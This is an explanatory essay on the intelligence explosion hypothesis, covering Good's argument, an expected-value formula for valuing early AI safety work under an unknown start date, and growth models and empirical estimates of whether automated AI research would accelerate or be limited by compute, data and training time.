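# The intelligence explosion hypothesis and the value of early AI safety work when the date is unknown

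## What the hypothesis says and what has to be estimated

The intelligence explosion hypothesis is the idea that AI systems able to do AI research could build better AI systems, which would build better ones still, until advances that would otherwise take years arrived within months or less. The statistician I. J. Good proposed it in 1965. For decades, people discussed it mainly outside universities, in popular books, internet forums and workshops. AI companies now use AI systems to do a good part of their research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, called on governments to treat preparing for an explosion as an urgent priority.

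Early safety work is research, policy work or field-building that people do now to make advanced AI less dangerous. Its value is hard to estimate because nobody knows when an intelligence explosion would begin, or whether one will. A technique that suits the systems of 2030 may be useless if the explosion comes in 2050, and a programme that needs twenty years to produce results will be too late if it comes in 2030. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues wrote that their institute did not know exactly when the explosion would come but still wanted to improve its consequences.

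### Good's argument and its successors

Good's argument, which the philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes and rebuilds, has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

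The third step follows from the first two. Chalmers explains that if people designed the machine, and it designs better than people do, then it can design something better than itself. But that yields only one better machine, not an explosion. Good also needed the premise that the design step can repeat, so that the first AI builds a second, the second a third, and so on. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds this premise implicit in the passage. Good took it for granted in the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones.

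Repetition is still not enough, because the gains must not shrink too quickly. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, on some agreed scale, then after 49 rounds the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. But Chalmers considers the objection that a gain of 10% might lead to a gain of only 5% in the next round, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case the total gain never passes about 21%, however many rounds follow. He calls the assumption that rules this out the proportionality thesis (more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems) and regards it as the most crucial one in the argument. The length of a round also matters. At one round a month, 49 rounds take about four years, but at one every five years they take 245, which is too slow to count as an explosion.

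*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes two remarks by Good that summaries often omit. Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong, but the four steps do not depend on it.

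Later writers put numbers and structure on the loop. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Solomonoff (1985) observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years. He reasoned that adding a community of artificial computer scientists as large as the human one would cut the halving time to two years, and that it would keep falling as cheaper machines enlarged the community. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machine researchers double their own speed after two years, then after one year, then after six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time the speed is infinite. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's idea, because a machine's thinking can get faster without getting better.

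In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much intelligence an AI system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, and used a pile of uranium as an illustration. If each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, the reaction dies away. Slightly more than one gives steady growth, and well over two gives a bomb. Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into premises that a critic can deny one at a time: there will be AI at the human level, then AI beyond any human, then AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

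### Three claims that people run together

People who accept or reject "the intelligence explosion" may mean any of three claims: that AI will become very capable, that AI will speed up AI research, or that this faster research will produce AI that speeds up research even more. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

It is now hard to dispute that AI is becoming very capable. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas those in 2023 managed tasks that take a few seconds. But this capability does not translate directly into faster research. Chan and colleagues also note that AI systems can do well on benchmarks without raising productivity in real work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can complete.

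The figures on the speed-up of research mostly measure how much of the work AI does. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic puts the AI share of its approved code at over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also tracks how much of its research and development AI carries out while people supervise only at a high level. That share was 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. These are large changes, but they don't measure how much faster research gets done. Even if AI did half of a project instantly, the project would still take half as long as before if people did the rest at their old pace.

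An intelligence explosion requires each speed-up in research to bring the next one sooner, and this is the least settled part of the hypothesis. If AI doubled the pace of research only once, ten years of progress would take five, but the pace would then stay constant. For the pace to keep rising in this way, AI research labour has to grow fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the necessary threshold and that newer systems are probably approaching it. They focus on an explosion driven only by better algorithms, data and code, because a company can use improved software in its research almost at once, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

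Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, even if people still do nearly all the work or the gains soon taper off. Recursive self-improvement in this sense is already happening, but that does not imply that there will be an intelligence explosion.

### Start date and blow-up date

The date to estimate is the start date, when AI systems do enough of the research for the feedback loop to take over. Many mathematical models of the loop also produce a blow-up date, when the modelled quantity reaches infinity. The two dates are easy to confuse, and Solomonoff's essay shows how far apart they can be.

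Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to ten thousand human brains would cost 100 billion dollars in 1985 and 100 million forty years later. His calculation starts at that later date, around 2025. If society then spent 10 million dollars a year on machine researchers, his equations reached infinity in about 11 years. Spending ten times as much shortened this to 4.6 years, and spending a tenth as much lengthened it to 21.5 years. Solomonoff did not expect growth to become infinite, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down, and he settled for a growth factor of at least 100. Ord takes the same view of current models and is not sure that anyone in the field believes in the infinity. A model of this kind can fit well for a while, but it must fail before the date when it predicts infinity.

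In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, a blow-up date that has just passed. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) recounts that the exact day was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday) and that the real margin of error was five and a half years either way. The projections stayed fairly accurate through the 1980s and began to falter around 1993, some 33 years before the blow-up date, because people chose to have fewer children. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster never believed the population would become infinite and expected social, biological or ecological limits to step in first. For AI, a planner can't tell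 from a blow-up date when the acceleration begins or how far it goes. Only start dates belong in the date distribution, the set of probabilities that a forecaster spreads over the possible dates, including "never".

### Expected value and the master formula

Because nobody knows when an intelligence explosion would start, nobody can say what a piece of safety work will achieve. We can still estimate the work's expected value, which is the average worth of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

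Suppose a town is considering a sea wall. There is a 2% chance that a great flood will come during the wall's lifetime and do £100 million of damage, half of which the wall would prevent. The expected value of the wall is 0.02 × 0.5 × £100 million, or £1 million. This is the most the town should pay if it cares only about the average result. It is not a prediction of what will happen, since there is a 98% chance that the wall will prevent nothing.

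Safety work has the same structure, except that the flood may come in any of several periods and the wall may hold better in some than in others. For each period t, the calculation needs four numbers:

- p(t), the probability that the start date falls in that period;
- q(t), the probability of a catastrophe if it does, without the extra work;
- s(t), the share of that risk which one unit of work removes;
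- V(t), the value of what the work saves if it prevents the catastrophe.

The expected value of the unit of work is the sum over all periods:

**E = Σ p(t) × q(t) × s(t) × V(t)**

The product of the last three factors is the leverage of the work, which is the good it does if the explosion starts in that period. The formula is therefore an average of the leverage, weighted by the date distribution. If an explosion never starts, the leverage is zero, since there is no explosion to make safer. AI could also cause a catastrophe without an explosion, and work that guards against that too is worth more than the formula implies.

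### Ten researcher-years in 2027

Suppose ten researchers spend 2027 on AI safety. Their ten researcher-years are one unit of work. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the start date is either 2030 or 2050 and that the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, about eight billion people. All the other numbers in the table are invented.

| | Start date 2030 | Start date 2050 |
|---|---|---|
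| Chance of catastrophe, q | 20% | 10% |
| Share of that risk removed, s | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Lives at stake, V | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Leverage, q × s × V | 16,000 lives | 800 lives |

The same ten researcher-years do twenty times as much good if the explosion starts in 2030 than if it starts in 2050. A factor of two comes from q. An early start leaves less time to prepare, and Chan and colleagues point out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. The remaining factor of ten comes from s. By 2050, other researchers would probably have found much of what the ten found in 2027 (diminishing returns), and work from 2027 may not fit the systems of 2050 (nearsightedness).

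If 2030 and 2050 have a 50% chance each, the expected value is half of 16,000 plus half of 800, or 8,400 lives. With a 10% chance of 2030 and a 90% chance of 2050, it is 1,600 plus 720, or 2,320 lives, and more than two thirds of that comes from 2030. If the chances are 10% for 2030, 60% for 2050 and 30% for never, the expected value is 2,080 lives.

Calculating the leverage from the average date gives the wrong answer. If 2030 and 2050 are equally likely, the average date is 2040. If the leverage falls by the same proportion every year, it is about 3,600 lives in 2040, less than half of the correct 8,400. A planner who relies only on a best guess at the date can therefore be badly wrong, even if the guess is good.

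In this formula, the kind of work determines whether earlier or later dates count for more. Suppose the ten people spend 2027 training students instead. By 2030 the students have done little, and s is 1 in 1,000,000. By 2050 they have trained students of their own, and s is 1 in 100,000. With q and V as before, the leverage is 1,600 lives for 2030 and 8,000 for 2050, so the later date counts for more.

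Of the four factors, p(t) is the date distribution, and q and s change with the date for the reasons above. The example simplifies by using the same V for both dates. In practice V changes with the population, and it changes much more if one counts future generations or asks whether the work averts a catastrophe or only delays it. The cost of the ten researchers does not depend on the start date, since their employer pays the salaries in 2027 whatever happens later. Some work could also shift the date distribution, as a law that slowed AI research would. The value of such work is the expected loss without it, the sum of p × q × V, minus the expected loss with it.

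A factor that is the same for every date can be taken outside the sum. If V is constant, doubling it doubles the value of both research and teaching. This leaves their order unchanged, though it strengthens the case for both over other uses of the money. But an error in s for one date can reverse the order. If the two dates are equally likely, research is worth 8,400 lives and teaching 4,800. If the research team's s for 2030 were a quarter of the figure in the table, research would be worth only 2,400 lives, less than teaching.

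## Testing whether automated AI research would accelerate

Once AI does all the research, every advance in AI lets the same chips run more AI researchers but also makes the next improvement harder to find. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, compares these two effects in a toy model.

In the toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can now run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. The doublings then take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. If the pattern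 continues, the intervals add up to eight months, and efficiency becomes infinite at that point. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the number of researchers doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the number of papers needed for a doubling grows by less than a factor of two and slows down if it grows by more.

### From Jones's equation to a feedback loop

The standard model generalises this comparison. It starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy:

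**dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ**

In work on AI, A is the quality of software, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and E is the amount of research labour (earlier, E stood for expected value). A can be measured by the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard. If the requirement halves, A has doubled. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that A rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, using the standard of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

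The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the labour doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. Ord takes λ to be at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, which he calls the stepping-on-toes effect.

The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Ord calls this the fishing-out effect. It is easiest to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which gives the proportional growth rate g:

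**g = E^λ / A^β**

If β is 1 and labour stays constant, g halves every time A doubles. A fixed human workforce therefore makes slower and slower proportional progress, and steady growth requires ever more researchers.

Full automation changes this, because the workforce now grows with the software. The derivation takes four lines:

1. With a fixed stock of chips, research labour is proportional to software quality: E = kA.
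2. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ.
3. Collecting the powers of A gives dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β).
4. Writing c for k^λ and ε for λ − β gives **dA/dt = c × A^(1+ε)**.

The growth rate is now g = c × A^ε, where ε = λ − β. As software improves, its proportional growth speeds up if ε is positive and slows down if ε is negative. The returns to research effort, r, are λ/β, so ε = β(r − 1), and growth accelerates when r is above 1.

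The derivation depends mostly on its first equation, for which Chan and colleagues give two justifications. If software improves by needing less compute to run, doubling its efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. If it improves by needing less compute to train, the researchers become more capable rather than more numerous. The equation then holds only if the gain in capability is equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, which Chan and colleagues call a potentially questionable assumption.

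### Below, at and above the threshold

How the pace changes over time follows from g = c × A^ε. When A grows at the rate g, A^ε grows at the rate εg, and so does g itself. In symbols, dg/dt = εg², which has a simple solution:

**1/g(t) = 1/g₀ − εt**

Here g₀ is the initial growth rate. At the current growth rate g, software's doubling time is about 0.693/g, so the doubling time changes by the same amount every month.

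If r is below 1, ε is negative and each doubling takes longer than the last. Progress slows but never stops, and it may still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson give the example of r = 0.7 and an initial doubling time of one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

If r is exactly 1, the doubling time stays the same and growth is exponential. This would be an unlikely coincidence, although Eth and Davidson suggest governments might keep growth close to exponential by tightening rules when progress speeds up and loosening them when it slows down.

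If r is above 1, the doubling time shrinks by a fixed amount every month and therefore reaches zero. Setting 1/g(t) to zero gives the blow-up date:

**T = 1/(εg₀)**

In this equation, any acceleration at all leads to a blow-up date, because A is raised to a power. Other equations allow acceleration without a blow-up date. In Ord's example, dA/dt = A × log(A), growth keeps getting faster forever, but A is finite at every date. So even good evidence that progress would accelerate is not evidence for a blow-up date.

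The meaning of r varies between papers. Here it always means λ/β, but Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 in both notations, and the values are almost the same when β is close to 1, so the difference is easy to miss. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the ratio is 1.386 and the exponent is 1.39. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, however, they are 1.25 and 1.08.

### How researchers estimate r

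Researchers can estimate r before anyone has automated research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human workforce behind it has grown. If both have grown at steady rates for years, g = E^λ / A^β is constant, so its numerator and denominator grow equally fast. λ times the growth rate of labour therefore equals β times the growth rate of software quality, and r, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of software quality divided by that of labour. If software quality doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years, r is 2.

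This shortcut can put r on the wrong side of 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried it on the chess program Stockfish. The program's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, high enough for an explosion. But efficiency did not grow steadily, and it jumped in 2020 when Stockfish switched to neural networks. When Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to 255 measurements of the program's strength, allowing for random jumps, they estimated r at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, which is probably too low for an explosion.

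Most fields have no such detailed record. For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over a period and the number of people who had published on the subject. Computer vision, for example, doubled its efficiency every nine months between 2012 and 2022. They used Bayesian inference, which starts from a wide spread of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. The table shows their central estimates. The values of r for the last four fields are as reported by Eth and Davidson.

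| Field | λ | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | 1.33 | 5.42 | 0.25 |
| Stockfish | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.41 | 0.99 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.48 | 1.02 | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical formulas | 2.14 | 0.65 | 3.5 |

The last four values of r differ slightly from λ divided by β because each column has its own central estimate. λ and β are each much less certain than their ratio. For computer vision, the plausible range is 0.3 to 6.0 for λ but 0.8 to 2.4 for r. This is because, when growth is steady, the data can determine only the ratio: a field with λ = 2 and β = 1 produces the same record as one with λ = 1 and β = 0.5. In the US economy, labour and productivity rise so closely together that 67 years of data are only about as useful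 as three years for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ is zero there, which would mean that the number of researchers makes no difference.

The estimates that matter most for AI are in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research labour. Their central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, so even its lower end is just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, and both include values below the threshold, which would mean a fizzle.

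Counting papers on language misses relevant research in other fields. Ho and Whitfill point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique inspired by research on computer vision. They therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and its spending on computing since late 2022. They estimate yearly growth rates of 0.85 for staff, 1.3 for computing and 1.1 for software quality (these are continuous rates, so 0.69 means doubling every year). With computing weighted at two thirds, roughly its share of the research budget, the combined input grows at about 1.15 a year, and r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96.

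This second estimate deserves as much attention as the higher ones because it uses data from a leading AI company and falls on the other side of the threshold. But it is biased downward because it leaves out the academic research that OpenAI also draws on. Staff and computing have probably grown more slowly there, so including that research would raise r. Based on these figures, I don't consider either outcome unlikely.

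Eth and Davidson wrote before these estimates came out and relied on the earlier ones. They gave computer vision more weight than chess or linear programming, because it is closer to the systems that would do AI research, and concluded that r is probably above 1. To allow for a fixed stock of chips, they suggested lowering the best guess to somewhere between 0.5 and 2. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same equation and threshold, and treats the software estimates as suggestive but not conclusive, which still seems right.

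### What the historical record cannot show

All these estimates describe research done by people while computing power was growing fast. Full automation would change the workforce, and a software-driven explosion would have to happen without the extra computing power. Chan and colleagues note that some software improvements help only in very large training runs. Some of the progress attributed to research effort may therefore have come from more chips, in which case the historical estimates of r are too high.

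The size of the new workforce is also a problem. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, that is enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies employ thousands. Economists have checked Jones's equation mostly against growth of a few per cent a year, and it gives absurd results for a jump this large. With λ = 1.40, a thousand times as much labour makes progress nearly 16,000 times faster. Software that used to double every 4.5 months would then double every twelve minutes, which is too little time to run an experiment.

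A λ above 1 is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic but hope that the ratio is still about right.

The true value of r could also be higher than the estimates. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools for the AI system. They also count researchers without regard to ability, although even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one brilliant one. Ord makes a related criticism of the model itself, arguing that if A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion of labour, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence.

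Ho and Whitfill think more statistical analysis of existing data would add little, and propose experiments instead. One would measure how much software progress comes from better training data. Another would give researchers computing budgets of random size and compare how much they discover.

Cunningham and colleagues instead measure the loop as it is now, with people still in it. They add up the effects of every route by which better software speeds up the search for further improvements. Under full automation there are two effects, a direct one with exponent 1 − β and one through AI labour with exponent λ. Progress accelerates if the exponents sum to more than 1, which is the same condition as r > 1. The effect through AI labour is weaker while people still do part of the work.

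Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of how capable AI systems are, made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. That is well below the threshold, but the gain has been rising. The calculation is rough and covers only the current strength of the feedback loop, so r could still be above 1 after full automation.

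### A worked example

Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r = 1.386 and ε = 0.39. Chan and colleagues combine these values with an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Suppose this is the pace on the day AI takes over all the research, with no sudden jump from the larger workforce.

The initial growth rate, g₀, is 0.693/4.5, or 0.154 a month, which puts the blow-up date 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or 16.65, months after the start. Equivalently, the doubling time starts at 4.5 months and shrinks by 0.39 × 0.693, or 0.27, months every month, so it reaches zero after 4.5/0.27, or about 17, months.

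Progress is ten times faster than at the start once 1/g has fallen to a tenth of its initial value. This happens after 15.0 months, when 90% of the time to the blow-up date has passed.

| Months since full automation | Doubling time at the current pace | Pace compared with the start | Software quality compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 months | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.9 months | 1.6 | 3 |
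| 12 | 1.3 months | 3.6 | 26 |
| 15 | 2 weeks | 10 | 380 |
| 16 | 5 days | 26 | 4,100 |

At a constant pace, software would improve only tenfold in 15 months. Most of the difference comes from the last few months, when the equation is least believable.

Chan and colleagues give about 17 months, or 1.5 years, for the tenfold speed-up. This is close to the blow-up date of 16.65 months only by coincidence, since the two figures measure different things. The comparable figure is 15.0 months, which is about two months shorter because the two calculations define "doubling time" differently. In the calculation above, 4.5 months is how long a doubling would take if the pace stayed at its starting level. Because the pace rises, the first doubling takes 3.9 months. Chan and colleagues instead assume that the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months and that each later one takes 76% as long as the one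 before. They add up nine doublings, slightly more than the 8.5 that a tenfold speed-up requires.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) work out both versions in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the blow-up date moves from 16.65 to 19.00 months, and 90% of the later date is 17.1 months, in line with Chan and colleagues. Both versions are valid, but two forecasts must use the same one to be comparable.

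Other inputs matter far more than this definition. For instance, all the example dates are proportional to the initial doubling time. The 700-fold gain since GPT-2 corresponds to a doubling about every nine months, which would put the blow-up date at 33 months. Eth and Davidson guess that adding a large number of automated researchers might cut the doubling time to a month or two. If it were one month, the blow-up date would come in less than four months.

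The values of λ and β also matter, even if r stays the same. With r = 1.386 but λ = 1, which fits the idea that researchers at best add to each other's work, β is 0.72, ε is 0.28, and the blow-up date is 23 months away. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32 by default. Its r of 1.25 is not much lower than 1.386, but its ε is only 0.08. With the same 4.5 months at the start, progress takes 73 months to become ten times faster, and the blow-up date is almost seven years away. The comparison is loose because GATE measures research effort in dollars rather than people. Still, a planner needs ε to estimate how fast an explosion would unfold, and r can be estimated much better than ε from the historical data.

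## Finding what could slow, limit or stop the acceleration

Jones's equation counts only research labour. AI research also needs chips for experiments, data to train on and time for training runs, and people may still have to do some of the work. Any of these could limit progress even if r is above 1. Some would prevent an explosion, while others would only slow it or end it sooner.

### Whether labour can replace computing power

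If AI supplies a thousand times as many researchers but the stock of chips stays the same, each researcher can run only a thousandth as many experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If firms use 2% more computing per worker when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing, σ is 2. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Taxis and drivers are complements, because extra drivers are of little use without extra taxis.

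The standard formula for research effort F, with computing K, labour L and a weight γ for computing, is:

**F = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ**

If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows but computing does not, with the two weighted equally.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
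| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 times | 1,000 times | 250,000 times |

If σ is 0.5, research effort can never more than double. But the three columns are fairly close after a tenfold increase in labour, so the early stages of automation may not show which one applies.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the growth equation. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's part of research effort grows with the software, so r must exceed 1/(1−γ). With equal weights, that threshold is 2, higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then cause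 an explosion too.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu compared wages, computing prices, staff numbers and computing power in 27 yearly observations of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the baseline version σ is 2.58, so computing and labour are strong substitutes. In the alternative version it is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which the inputs are perfect complements.

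The two versions make different assumptions about what researchers need. The baseline assumes they need raw computing power, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Firms spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace labour. The alternative assumes researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, which grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Firms still spent a growing share on experiments instead of switching to labour, which is consistent with the two being complements.

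Neither estimate is reliable. If the baseline were right, adding the size of training runs should not have changed σ, but it did. The baseline σ also falls to 0.89, on the complements side, when Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices differently. The alternative has a worse data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no records of computing used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-size experiments the same for all firms and years, even though it is the key input in the alternative. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

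The usual reply to the computing bottleneck is that researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that people already extrapolate from very small models to large ones. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, cite interviews in which AI researchers expected to be only 40% slower with a tenth of the computing power. However, extrapolation has to keep improving, because if a useful experiment always takes a thousandth of the computing power of a full training run, a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number of experiments.

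The most useful data would therefore show how small an experiment can be and still predict results at full size, and whether that minimum size is shrinking relative to the largest models. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ directly. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between employing people, running experiments and running AI researchers.

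### How long each round takes

Each round of improvement adds a finite amount, so a mathematical model can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds happen before then. If every round takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year. Ord concludes that if rounds have a fixed or minimum length, the model cannot reach infinity by any date, however much each round achieves.

Ord proves that growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Suppose the generations take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, each half as long as the last. Infinitely many of them fit into two years, so a gain of one point per generation is enough to reach infinity in that time. But if they take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on (12 divided by the number of the generation), the total time is infinite, and no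 finite gain per generation is enough to reach infinity by any date.

Growth can still be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. In one of Ord's examples, a measure of intelligence grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. If the rate keeps rising this way, the measure is about 310 times higher after a year, compared with three times higher at a steady 10% a month.

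Li and colleagues prove a matching result for Jones's equation, assuming that new software takes a fixed time to reach the AI researchers. If the delay is three months, the software of the past three months determines the workforce of the next three, so progress in that period must be finite. The same holds for every later period. With r = 1.386, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that is 100 times better than at the start becomes 10,000 times better than at the start after 6.4 months, and 100 million times better after another 6.4.

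A delay removes the blow-up date but doesn't make the explosion harmless. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. The proof by Li and colleagues also holds only if every improvement goes through the delay, but some routes are much faster than others. Ord's examples range from seconds, for an AI system that rewrites the tools around it, to decades, for a new way of making chips. He expects the fastest routes to run out of gains quickly if nothing else improves. Progress would then accelerate while rounds get shorter, continue at a high but steady rate once they can't get any shorter, and level off as the technology approaches its limits.

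In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the delay matters more as research speeds up, but difficulties in coordinating researchers or dividing up the work can become limits earlier. Ord suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times, which would show how much further they could be shortened.

### Training runs, data and work that AI cannot do

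Training runs are the most obvious reason for a minimum time between generations of AI systems. Chan and colleagues report that a run can take three months or more. If progress became ten times faster and training sped up to match, a three-month run would have to finish in about nine days.

In a variant of their simulation, Davidson and Houlden required training time to halve each time the pace of software progress doubled, and used part of the software gains to shorten the runs. This changed their main results by no more than two percentage points. But they set no minimum for the length of a run, so their test does not answer Ord's concern. Companies can also improve a model after its main training run, though nobody knows by how much.

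Data could run short sooner. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also find it hard to produce useful examples for systems more capable than themselves. In mathematics and coding, companies have partly solved this by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an AI system can make a change and measure the result. It is less suited to biology, where laboratory results are slower, noisier and more expensive. AI research might therefore keep accelerating during a data shortage while AI's other abilities lag behind. Ord makes a similar point about tasks whose results cannot be scored automatically.

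Work that AI cannot do limits how much research can speed up. If people still do 10% of the work at their old pace, research can become at most ten times faster, and if they do 1%, a hundred times. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over the remaining work. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model, covering both software and hardware, in which fast enough automation leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But they know of no data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks would slow research, which makes it hard to judge whether automation will be fast enough.

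### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden estimate how large a software-driven explosion would be. Their estimate starts when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold computing power constant and assume that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks. The results depend mostly on three inputs.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
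|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Here r includes a discount for the fixed stock of chips, so the threshold for acceleration is 1. Each simulation draws its inputs at random from these ranges and then follows software through successive doublings. Each doubling lowers r by a fixed amount, until r reaches zero at the limits of software. In the median case, r drops below 1 after a sixth of these doublings, and progress then slows.

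In about 60% of the simulations, more than three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in about 40% they happen within four months. More than ten years of progress happen within one year in about 20% of the simulations, and within four months in about 10%. Progress here means total AI progress at the recent rate, half of which Davidson and Houlden attribute to software and half to computing. Software alone would therefore have to advance by six years at its recent rate to produce three years of total progress.

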